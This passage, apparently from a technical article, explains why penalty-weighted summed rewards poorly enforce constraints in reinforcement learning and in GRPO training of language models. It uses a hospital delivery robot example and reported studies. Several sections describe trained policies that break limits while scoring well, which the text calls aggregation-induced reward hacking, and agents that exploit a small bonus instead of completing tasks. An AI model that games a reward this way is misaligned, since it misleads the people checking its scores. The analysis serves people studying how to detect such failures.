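In a second test, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, reaching 54% at a weight of 1, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target met the requirement with 74% accuracy, although 84% was achievable at the target. They concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight. As in the sparsity example, the difficulty was the amount of searching needed.

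### Problems that no weight solves

For some problems, searching longer would not help. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with a single variable x between 0 and π/2, where the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. Since cos x falls as x rises, the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, which is π/6, where cos x is about 0.87.

If we replace the limit with a penalty on the whole cost, we minimise cos x + c · sin x. For any positive weight c, this function rises and then falls across the range, so its minimum is at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the limit but gives a cos x of 1 instead of 0.87. If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie. Even setting c to the correct shadow price, about 0.58 here, puts the minimum at π/2, which violates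 the limit.

This happens because the possible pairs of sin x and cos x form a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line towards the origin for as long as it touches the curve, and the last point it touches is always an end of the curve. A designer could check for such a bulge by tracing the curve near the limit, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that this would mean solving the constrained problem first.

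Penalising only the excess works better. Minimising cos x + c · max(sin x − 0.5, 0) gives the correct answer for any c above about 1.73. This threshold is three times the shadow price because the penalty must make the objective higher at the far end, π/2, than at the correct answer, as well as at nearby points. When c is between 0.58 and 1.73, the objective is lower at the correct answer than at nearby points but lower still at π/2, so where a learner finishes may depend on where it starts. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism, and the example illustrates why.

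The example also assumes that the learner must commit to one value of x. If it could choose between the two ends by coin toss, it would average 0.5 on both quantities, which meets a limit on the average and beats 0.87. Randomizing doesn't help with a network that has to fit into a device's memory, but it is often the best solution for a policy with a limit on average cost, where it causes a different problem for weights.

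The robot from the earlier example can only drive fast, delivering 12 parcels on 120 units of energy, or slowly, delivering 9 on 80. Its best policy under an average limit of 100 units is to choose each speed with equal probability. With a penalty on all energy used, a weight below the shadow price of 0.075 makes fast driving best, and a weight above it makes slow driving best. At exactly 0.075, fast driving scores 12 − 9 = 3 and slow driving scores 9 − 6 = 3. Every mixture of the two also scores 3, including mixtures far over the limit, so the reward gives the learner no reason to choose the equal mixture.

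Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls reliance on the right weight "the scalarization fallacy" and uses a two-state problem to show how badly this can go wrong. The agent starts in a left-hand or a right-hand state, and only its first step counts. It is scored on the task and on a second measure, whose average must not fall below zero. In the right-hand state, it earns 1 point on both. In the left-hand state, it can stay and earn 0 on both, or move and earn +1 on the task and −1 on the second measure.

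Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8 and, when it does, stays there with probability p. The second measure averages 0.2 − 0.8(1 − p), which is at least zero only if p is 0.75 or more. At p = 0.75 the task earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. An agent that cannot randomise has to stay every time, since moving every time breaks the limit, and it earns only 0.2. A weighted reward does no better. Moving is worth 1 minus the weight, so the agent always moves if the weight is below 1 and always stays if it is above 1. At a weight of 1, every policy scores 0.4. This is the best task reward possible within the limit, but because all policies tie, maximising the weighted reward does not single out p = 0.75.

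The best policy also depends on how often the agent starts on the left. If it starts there half the time, it can move every time without breaking the limit. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action in a state never depends on how often episodes start there.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more practical example, in which an agent patrols three regions. From the central region, it must move to one of the two outer regions, and from an outer region it can either stay or return to the centre. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each outer region and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

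Suppose the agent now gets 1 point per step in the centre and a fixed number of points per step in each outer region. If both outer regions give less than 1, the agent returns to the centre whenever it can and spends half its time there, leaving too little for the other two. If either gives more than 1, the agent does best by staying forever in whichever gives more. If both give exactly 1, every way of moving around earns the same reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say the task is not contrived.

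It is less clear how much this matters in a large problem. The blog post mentions a result from Altman's book that a finite CMDP with n limits always has a best policy that randomises in at most n states. A robot with one limit on an average may therefore need to choose randomly in only one of thousands of states. If that state has little effect on the outcome, a policy without randomness may be nearly as good. In the two-state problem, the outcome depends entirely on that state, so a policy without randomness loses half the reward.

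### The reward hypothesis

These examples bear on the long-running debate over Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is true without qualification, every requirement can be expressed as a reward, and the only difficulty is finding that reward. The blog post concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes constraints.

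In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling, John Martin and colleagues (2023) showed that the hypothesis holds only if someone's preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth axiom about delay. One of the standard axioms, *independence*, says that if you prefer B to A, you should also prefer a coin flip between B and a third option to a coin flip between A and that same option.

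A limit on an average can violate this. Suppose the robot's energy limit of 10 units applied to the average shift. Option A uses 12 units for 19.2 deliveries and breaks the limit. Option B uses 8 units for 16.4 deliveries and meets it, so the hospital prefers B. Now suppose the robot follows the chosen option on only half its shifts and follows B on the rest. Choosing A gives an average of 10 units and 17.8 deliveries, while choosing B still gives 8 units and 16.4 deliveries. Both meet the limit, so the hospital now prefers A. No reward can reproduce this reversal, because if B has a higher expected reward than A, then following B on half the shifts also has a higher expected reward than following A on half, as long as the robot does the same thing on the other shifts.

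An absolute limit conflicts with another axiom, *continuity*, which requires accepting a small enough chance of the worst outcome for a good enough chance of the best one. Someone who means "never" rejects that trade however small the chance of the worst outcome. With a finite penalty M, an agent that maximizes expected reward always accepts the trade once that chance is small enough.

A penalty is the right tool if someone can state how much better the robot must perform to justify one more close pass. The limit was then only a rough summary of that trade-off. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the hospital must have such a trade-off, even if it has never worked it out, because nobody means "never" and letting robots into the corridors at all accepts some small risk. But the hospital in the example has agreed only on a limit, and the shadow price that converts the limit into a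 penalty depends on how well the robot can be made to perform.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) derived exact conditions for when a single reward that depends only on the current state and action can express a task. They considered three classes of task and found that most tasks in each class fail the conditions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, by Tom Zahavy, Brendan O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), is compatible with this result despite its title. They studied a family of problems that includes CMDPs and also found that a fixed reward cannot express them all. Their solution lets the reward depend on more than the current state and action, because it changes during training in response to what the policy does, as it does in multiplier methods.

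The impossibility results concern rewards defined on the original state, and designers can often add to the state. Jiang and colleagues give the agent a running total of the cost so far in the episode. The agent receives the ordinary task reward until the total passes the budget. It then loses a weight λ (lambda) times the whole total, and λ more for each further unit of cost. An infinite λ gives the best policy that never exceeds the budget in any episode. Such a policy might be impossible without the running total.

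Jiang and colleagues also prove that a finite weight is enough to keep the probability of going over the budget below a chosen level α (alpha). It suffices that

λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄) / (α · budget)

where Ψ* is the best expected return with no limit and Ψ̄ is the best return when no episode may go over. For the delivery robot, these are 20.45 and 18. With a budget of 10 units and α = 0.01, λ has to be at least 24.5, so a shift that goes over costs at least 245 points. This agrees with the rule about pM. No violation can gain the robot more than 2.45 deliveries on average, and 2.45 is 1% of 245. The guarantee is cautious, and calculating it requires both best returns, which the designer usually doesn't have before training. Jiang and colleagues suggest raising λ gradually from zero until the policy complies, or lowering it from a large value if the policy is too conservative, which is tuning again.

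They also analyse a version in which the agent loses λ only for each unit over the budget. For every positive λ, the resulting policy is the best one under some limit on the average excess. The weight determines that limit, but the designer finds out what it is only afterwards. A running total therefore lets the designer express "never go over the budget in any shift", but it doesn't let them set a limit on the average excess directly.

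A total that resets every shift also doesn't help with the limit on close passes, which applies to an average over many shifts. For that, the robot would need a memory that lasts from one shift to the next. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve their patrol problem with such a memory. For each outer region, the agent keeps a number that rises while the agent is behind on its required time there and falls while it is ahead. This number is how many points the region offers, and it is part of the state. When a region's number rises above 1 and is larger than the other region's, the agent switches from leaving that region at once to staying in it. The agent never follows a policy that would meet the requirements if continued forever, but its time in each region averages out to the required third.

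In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. But the memory has to keep updating after training ends, because freezing the numbers at their final values would give each region a fixed weight again, and the agent would go back to favouring the region with the highest weight.

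## What a summed reward cannot tell the people checking it

### Three policies with the same score

Suppose the hospital's engineers choose a weight of 0.5 for each unit of energy above 10 and a weight of 5 for each close pass. A shift then scores

deliveries − 0.5 × (energy above 10) − 5 × (close passes)

Three training runs produce three different policies:

| Policy | Deliveries | Energy | Close passes per shift | Penalties | Score |
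|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 18 |
| C | 18 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Policy A goes four units over the energy limit. Policy B meets the energy limit but saves time by driving past people at full speed, and its 0.4 close passes per shift are 40 times the limit of 0.01. Policy C meets both limits. All three score 18, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a policy breaks a limit, or which one.

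Knowing the number of deliveries helps a little. If the robot made 20 deliveries and scored 18, the penalties came to 2 points, which rules out C. But those 2 points could come from four units of energy, from 0.4 close passes, or from two units and 0.2 close passes. Picking the highest score doesn't guarantee compliance. A robot that uses 12 units and makes no close passes delivers 19.2 parcels and scores 18.2, which is higher than all three policies' scores, but it breaks the energy limit.

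Different combinations of rewards can add up to the same total, which *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "profile aliasing". For example, if a language model earns one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length, an answer that meets only the first criterion gets the same total as one that meets only the third.

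Near-ties like this also occur in practice. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained policies to heat and cool simulated commercial buildings and scored each one by a weighted sum of discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions, where lower is better. One group of policies learned from a fixed penalty on discomfort, another from a penalty weight that rose during training, and a third had a filter that replaced actions likely to make a room uncomfortable. After 400,000 training steps, their total losses were 0.050, 0.047 and 0.044, in that order, and the results of individual runs overlapped. Discomfort contributed 0.0057, 0.0022 and 0.0001 to those totals. The fixed-penalty policies caused 57 times as much discomfort as the filtered ones, but their total loss was only about 14% higher.

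### When and where the violations happen

Averaging the reward over shifts hides when violations happened. A robot that goes four units over the energy limit on every shift loses 2 points per shift. A robot that goes 40 units over on one shift in ten, and stays within the limit on the rest, loses 20 points on that shift, which also averages to 2. The steady excess suggests that the robot routinely takes on too much work, while the occasional one suggests a fault, such as a broken lift that forces the robot to take a longer route. The occasional large excess is also much more likely to leave the robot stranded in a corridor. Scores for individual shifts would show the difference, but not when in the shift the robot exceeded the limit.

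In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested trained policies on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. On one task, the policies trained with one method had an average cost of 20, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 204. These policies earned almost no reward, so nobody would use them, but their average cost did not reveal the problem. An episode's total cost also doesn't show whether the violations came in one burst. Tetteh and Fleming had to plot the running cost within episodes to find that the worst navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches.

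Discounting also distorts timing by shrinking the penalties for late violations. With γ = 0.99, a close pass at step 10 takes about 4.5 points off the discounted return, while one at step 300 takes off about 0.25. When the robot reaches step 300, the penalty for a close pass is still the full 5 points, so it still has a reason to slow down. But a forecast made at the start of the shift barely includes that penalty, so an early decision that makes a late violation likely, such as leaving the depot behind schedule, looks almost harmless.

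A designer can allow for discounting when setting a limit, but late violations can still slip through. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a limit on the rate of dangerous actions into a discounted limit with the formula

d ≈ (permitted rate) / (1 − γ)

With a permitted rate of 10% and γ = 0.99, the limit d is 10. The formula assumes that violations are spread evenly over time. If someone checks the discounted total only from the start of a 1,000-step episode, a policy could violate the constraint on every one of the last 770 steps and total 9.9, just within the limit. Tessler and colleagues train the critic on a discounted penalty but adjust the penalty weight using the original constraint, which they estimate from sampled episodes.

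Averages can also hide where violations happen. Policy B averages 0.4 close passes per shift of 20 deliveries, or 0.02 per delivery. Suppose one delivery per shift goes to the children's ward and all the close passes happen there. The rate on that ward is then 0.4 per delivery, 20 times the average.

An average can hide a concentrated problem even without the negative scores behind the "safety compensation" that Peng and colleagues describe. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) consider language models that become less likely to give safe answers after training on a new task, and measure this degradation separately for each prompt in a safety test. Suppose a degradation of more than 1 is unacceptable and the average may not exceed 0.1. If 5% of prompts degrade by 1.5 and the rest don't change, the average is only 0.075. Entesari and Fazlyab use this kind of example to prove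 that limiting the average does not control how many prompts degrade badly. The average still provides some information, because if no prompt improves, fewer than 10% can degrade by more than 1 without breaking the limit. But it doesn't show which prompts those are, and they may all concern the same subject.

A single weight can be too strong in some situations and too weak in others. In *Every Sample Counts* (2026), researchers trained a version of Llama 2 with the same fixed penalty for safe and unsafe requests, then plotted how likely the model was to refuse each kind. They found that the penalty discouraged refusals of safe requests too strongly and was too weak on unsafe ones. They could see this only because they plotted the two kinds of request separately.

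### Rising scores and rising violations

A summed reward rises whenever the task reward grows faster than the penalties. Early in training, the robot might make 12 deliveries within both limits and score 12. If it later learns policy A, it scores 18. The reward curve has risen by six points, even though the robot now exceeds its energy limit by four units.

Chen and colleagues recorded a similar change when they trained their fixed-penalty policies for longer. The table shows how much each part contributed to the total loss, in thousandths, averaged over two runs.

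| Training steps | Discomfort | Energy and carbon | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 10.1 | 38.6 | 48.7 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 25.9 | 47.1 |

The total improved slightly while discomfort more than doubled, because the savings on energy and carbon were larger than the added discomfort. Both the total and the discomfort fluctuated a lot in these runs, so the table is weak evidence that longer training makes a fixed penalty work worse. It does show that a small improvement in the total can hide a large change in compliance. For the filtered policies, total loss rose from 40.0 to 57.2 over the same period while discomfort stayed almost constant, at 0.12 and then 0.13, so the rising total would have been a misleading sign of worsening comfort.

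Violations can rise and fall during training. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) reports that violations by a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, fell quickly at first, then rose along with the reward between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Fast learning can also coincide with large violations. In *CRAX* (2026), a comparison of safe-learning methods, P3O had the highest average score for reaching good performance early, but during training it exceeded the cost budget by more than any other method on all but one task.

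An agent can also get a good task result while committing frequent violations that the result does not reveal. *DeliveryGym* (2026) trained a simulated courier on its earnings, which already reflected late or damaged food and travel costs. The courier's income rose by 38%, but it still ran 1.8 red lights and hit 2.8 obstacles per shift. Adding explicit penalties reduced red-light violations by 62% and collisions by 54%, and income was 14% higher than with training on earnings alone. Even with the penalties, the courier still ran about 0.7 red lights and hit about 1.3 obstacles per shift, which nobody could learn from its higher income.

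An older study shows that a large improvement in compliance can be just as hard to see. In *Direct Shape Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained a network to design wing-like shapes with as much lift as possible for their drag. To keep a shape's area close to that of a reference cylinder, they subtracted the relative difference in area from the reward. For about the first 2,000 attempts, the shapes had much the same areas as those from a network trained without the penalty. The network then began to match the target, and its best shape was within about 1% of it. Viquerat and colleagues write that this change was "barely visible" on the reward curve but particularly clear in a separate plot of the area.

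The small size of the penalty helps to explain this. The best shape without the penalty had an area 13% below the target, so correcting that error would gain only 0.13 points, while a shape the simulator could not evaluate scored −5. Correcting the area also made the shape less efficient, which offset some of the gain. The plots come from a single training run, but the arithmetic would apply to any run with a similarly small penalty.

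### A critic trained on the sum

If the reward is a sum, the critic's forecast of future reward is ambiguous in the same way. Without discounting, an accurate critic would forecast 18 at the start of a shift for each of the robot's three policies.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that such forecasts provide little insight into an agent's decisions. In a common test in which an agent lands a spacecraft, the reward adds up nine terms, including penalties for crashing and for using the engines. A standard critic combines all nine into one forecast. The forecasts add up in the same way as the rewards:

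Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and each Qᵢ is the part that comes from one term of the reward, with weight wᵢ. Q(s, a) is the weighted sum of these parts, and nobody can recover them from the sum alone.

A critic's errors add another possible explanation for any change in its forecast. If the forecast for policy B drops from 18 to 17, the robot may be about to make 0.2 more close passes per shift or one fewer delivery. Or the robot's behaviour may be unchanged and the critic may have become less accurate.

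*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that crashed into a vase instead of swerving. If the robot learned only a single value, the only available explanation is that swerving would have reduced that value by, for example, 3.451. If it learned a separate value for each objective, the explanation could be that swerving would have saved the vase but made hitting the family dog 0.5% more likely. The owner could then work out whether the robot overestimated the danger to the dog, in which case its predictions need correcting, or estimated it correctly but avoided a risk the owner would have accepted, in which case the weights on the objectives need correcting.

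### Relaxing a requirement by tuning

Hayes and colleagues also object that a hand-written reward leaves important trade-offs to engineers. They give the example of a reservoir whose operators must balance power generation, irrigation and flood risk. An engineer who assigns a number to each of these is guessing at the preferences of the government that should make the decision.

Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability for requirements. Suppose the hospital's engineers want more deliveries. They could raise the robot's energy limit from 10 units to 12, or they could lower the penalty weight from 0.7 to 0.5. Either change leads to a robot that uses 12 units. Raising the limit changes a number that the head of logistics is responsible for, and anyone who reads the change can see what it permits. Lowering the weight looks like routine tuning. It even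 appears to be an improvement, because the best achievable score rises from 18 to 18.2. Part of that rise comes from a smaller penalty for the same violation, so scores with different weights aren't comparable.

*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research showing that small changes to weights can change behaviour drastically. For the robot that can only drive fast or slowly, lowering the weight on excess energy from just above 0.15 to just below it raises energy use from 80 units to 120.

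Ramirez and colleagues also argue that without a stated limit, people can easily leave a violation unreported. In their example, the developers of a classifier that is supposed to treat two groups equally could accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy, then report only the accuracy. A stated limit, unlike a penalty weight, is a claim about the model that is either true or false, so other people can check it and dispute it.

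This argument applies more fully to some penalties than to others. The robot's energy penalty starts at 10 units, so a reader could find the limit in the reward code, even though the trained robot may exceed it. The penalty for close passes subtracts 5 points for every pass, and the hospital's limit of 0.01 appears nowhere in the code. An engineer can edit a stated limit as easily as a weight, so the hospital still needs someone to review the changes. The advantage of stating the limit is that the reviewer can understand a change from 10 units to 12 without knowing how the robot was trained.

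### Recording the costs separately

Engineers can train on a summed reward and still record each cost separately. The reward function has to measure energy use and close passes before it can penalise them, so saving the measurements takes little extra work. For the robot, two extra columns in its records are enough to distinguish policies A, B and C. Recording the time and place of each violation also recovers what averaging and discounting hide. Ramirez and colleagues accept that developers can measure the level a policy reaches under a fixed penalty, but they object that the penalty provides no stated level to compare it with. The hospital could fix this by keeping its written requirements next to the records.

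Separate records also let people recalculate scores with different weights. If both of the robot's penalties were doubled, policies A and B would score 16 and policy C would still score 18. Chen and colleagues did this for controllers that choose actions by planning with a model of the building. They reduced the weight on comfort and recalculated the scores without rerunning the controllers. At the original weight of 0.6, a controller with a hard comfort limit did about as well as the best one with a penalty. Below a weight of about 0.15, one with a suitable penalty did better. The recalculation was valid because the controllers did not use the score to choose actions. For policies that learn from the score, recalculating would show only how existing policies rank under the new weights, because training with those weights might produce different behaviour.

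Recording each penalized quantity does not change the training objective. If the records show that the robot uses 14 units of energy, the engineers know it has broken the limit, but they still have to guess a new weight and train again. The learner still receives only the sum, which can distort what it learns.

The records also don't show why a violation happened. Chen and colleagues' fixed-penalty policies left rooms uncomfortable because training failed to find the best policy under the penalty. That policy would have kept the rooms comfortable, since the penalty weight was about four times the shadow price of comfort, which they estimated using their planning controllers. They suspect that the learner struggled because every room in a building received the same reward, whichever room was uncomfortable. Someone who saw only the discomfort figures might instead conclude that the penalty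 was too small to make comfort worthwhile.

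## How summing rewards distorts what a model learns

Recording each part of the reward separately helps people check a policy, but the learner still trains on the sum. One popular method for training language models also rescales the sum first, which changes how much each part counts.

### Scoring answers against their group

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in 2024. It has no critic to forecast how well an answer should score. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and each answer i earns a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

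Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 and the others have −0.5. (The examples here use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.)

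Developers usually want more than correct answers. Long answers cost more to generate, a program can't run a tool call in the wrong format, and a helpful answer may still be unsafe. Correctness, length, format and safety each have their own score, but the formula takes only one number per answer, so the simplest solution is to add up the scores and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual approach and says researchers often take it without checking whether GRPO suits several rewards at once.

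### Different results, same advantage

Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for being correct and one for being short. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. An answer that is better on both criteria therefore gets no more credit than one that is better on only one.

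Liu and colleagues propose GDPO, which normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. When two answers have totals of 0 and 2, the better one gets 0.71 for correctness and 0.71 for length, which add up to 1.41. When the totals are 0 and 1, or 1 and 2, the answers differ on only one reward and the better one still gets 0.71. GDPO then normalises these sums across the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

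Separate normalisation can also distinguish answers that have the same total. The table shows an invented group of four, before the batch step.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Total | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

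Summing the rewards gives the only correct answer the same advantage as two wrong ones. Normalising each reward before summing gives the correct answer a larger advantage, because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group.

GDPO still leaves some ties. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are all zero, because the first reward contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second contributes exactly the opposite. Unequal weights would break the tie under both methods.

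Continuous rewards have the same problem. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images and scored each caption for accuracy, coverage and style. They prove that GRPO gives a caption the same advantage for any combination of scores with the same total, if the other captions in the group stay the same.

### A 4,000-token limit

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics. They trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, with 16 answers per problem. An answer earned one point for being correct and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, as the share of answers that were correct and the share that exceeded the token limit.

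| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% correct, 91.5% too long | 23.1% correct, 10.8% too long | 29.4% correct, 6.5% too long |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% correct, 85.6% too long | 50.2% correct, 2.1% too long | 53.1% correct, 0.2% too long |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% correct, 71.3% too long | 54.6% correct, 2.5% too long | 56.9% correct, 0.1% too long |

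The paper tests three models on five benchmarks, for 15 comparisons. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 and was more accurate in 10. In nine of the 15, the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. These small differences may be noise, because the paper doesn't report mathematics results averaged over several training runs, as it does for a separate tool-calling experiment with five runs.

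The training curves for the smallest model also show how an average can hide violations. Under both methods, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped at first. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest answer in each batch grew sharply, but the average length score stayed nearly perfect. A few very long answers barely change that average, and the yes-or-no score doesn't measure how far each one exceeds the limit. With GDPO, the longest answers kept getting shorter. Liu and colleagues attribute GRPO's decline to inaccurate advantages, although the curves alone can't establish the cause.

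They also tried reducing the weight on length so that the 7B model would prioritize correctness. The middle columns of the next table show the share of AIME answers over the length limit. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 changed that share by less than one percentage point under either method, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They argue that staying short is much easier than being correct, so the model learns to stay short first even when length has a lower weight.

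| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, brevity rewarded only if correct | GDPO, brevity rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

In the last two columns, only correct answers could earn the length point. Each reduction in the weight then led to more over-long answers, as a designer would expect. The response was still uneven, since under GDPO almost all of the increase came between weights of 1 and 0.75. At a weight of 1, the new condition raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. This may be a good trade if the 4,000-token limit is a preference, but if it is a requirement, the condition made compliance much worse, because wrong answers no longer earned anything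 for being short.

### The weight a term really has

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive how much each term counts after normalisation. Suppose an answer's reward is S = R − wV, where R is 1 if the answer is correct and V is 1 if it is unsafe. With bars for group means and σ for standard deviations, its advantage is

(S − S̄)/σ_S = [(R − R̄) − w(V − V̄)]/σ_S

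To compare the two terms on a common scale, let z_R = (R − R̄)/σ_R and z_V = (V − V̄)/σ_V. Each of these has a standard deviation of 1. Substituting them gives

advantage = (σ_R/σ_S) · z_R − (wσ_V/σ_S) · z_V

The effective weight of a term is therefore its nominal weight w times its spread, divided by the spread of the sum. The effective weight can change from one prompt to the next while w stays the same.

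In both cases below, four of eight answers are correct, and each unsafe answer gets a penalty of 1. In the first case, one correct answer is unsafe. In the second, two correct answers and two wrong answers are unsafe.

| | One unsafe answer in eight | Four unsafe answers in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of correctness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Spread of safety violations | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Spread of the sum | 0.52 | 0.76 |
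| Effective weight of correctness | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Effective weight of the penalty | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The nominal weights are equal, but with one unsafe answer the penalty's effective weight is only two thirds that of correctness. The penalty's effective weight also depends on which answer is unsafe. If the unsafe answer were one of the wrong ones, the spread of the sum would be 0.74 and the penalty's effective weight 0.48.

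A rare violation is still penalized when the effective weight is low, because a lone unsafe answer is further from the group average and so has a larger z_V. In the table's first case, the penalty term lowers that answer's advantage by 1.69, compared with 0.66 for each unsafe answer in the second case.

The size of the weight w has no effect when all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong. Correctness then has no spread, so the spread of the sum is just wσ_V and the effective weight is 1 for any positive w. A lone unsafe answer therefore gets an advantage of −2.47 whether the penalty is 1 point or 0.01.

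### The gridworld test

Girgis and colleagues tested this on a small task that resembles the delivery robot's. An agent starts on a random square of a 10 × 10 grid and earns 1 point for reaching a random goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, which carries a penalty. Each step drains the agent's battery by 5%, and the agent can recharge by standing still. It receives a second penalty whenever the battery falls below 10%. The researchers trained agents on groups of eight episodes, with weights on the lava penalty from 0 to 1.

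With the rewards summed before normalising, even the smallest positive lava weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. With each term normalised first, lava visits fell more gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached its goal more often. The formula may explain the abrupt change. In any group where all eight episodes reach the goal, or all eight fail, a lava weight of 0.01 has as much effect as a weight of 1. An agent that can walk around lava and still reach the goal should do so for any positive penalty, so avoiding lava at a weight of 0.01 isn't a mistake in itself. The lower rate of reaching the goal is better evidence of harm.

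In another test, Girgis and colleagues let the weights adjust during training, with a target of at most 1% for each kind of violation. With summed rewards, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned weights were small. The effective weights were larger and fluctuated more. With separate normalisation, the agent used more of the 1% allowance, and the five training runs were more alike. They report that separate normalisation also did better in their driving and arithmetic experiments.

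### Groups where almost nothing varies

In a much more damaging case, the added term was a small bonus instead of a penalty. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks worth 10 points each. The agents could also earn up to 0.1 points per attempt for predicting what they would observe next. Early in training, whole groups of attempts failed, so the bonus accounted for much of the variation in reward, and normalisation magnified that variation. The agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks.

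Reducing the weight on predictions from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 didn't help, and success ended at 1% or less with either weight. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the extra reward. The problem was worse than it would be in ordinary GRPO because the training software normalised over as many as 200 individual steps at once, which allows more extreme advantages. The weight also cancels only while the prediction reward accounts for most of the variation in the group.

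Removing the division doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Liu and colleagues tried it in their tool-calling experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of the resulting model's outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% under GDPO.

A group whose rewards have a small spread also gives a noisier update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's update. This bound quadruples when the spread halves and the noise stays the same. With no spread, the model learns nothing. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer questions about driving scenes, with eight answers per question. By the end of training, all eight answers to every question scored the same, so the advantages were all zero.

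This is a particular problem for limits. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) points out that a group that satisfies every constraint and a group that fails every constraint can produce the same advantages. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong and 6,000 tokens long, a yes-or-no reward for staying under 4,000 does not train the model to shorten them. GDPO doesn't change this, because it also learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every answer.

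### Objections to normalising separately

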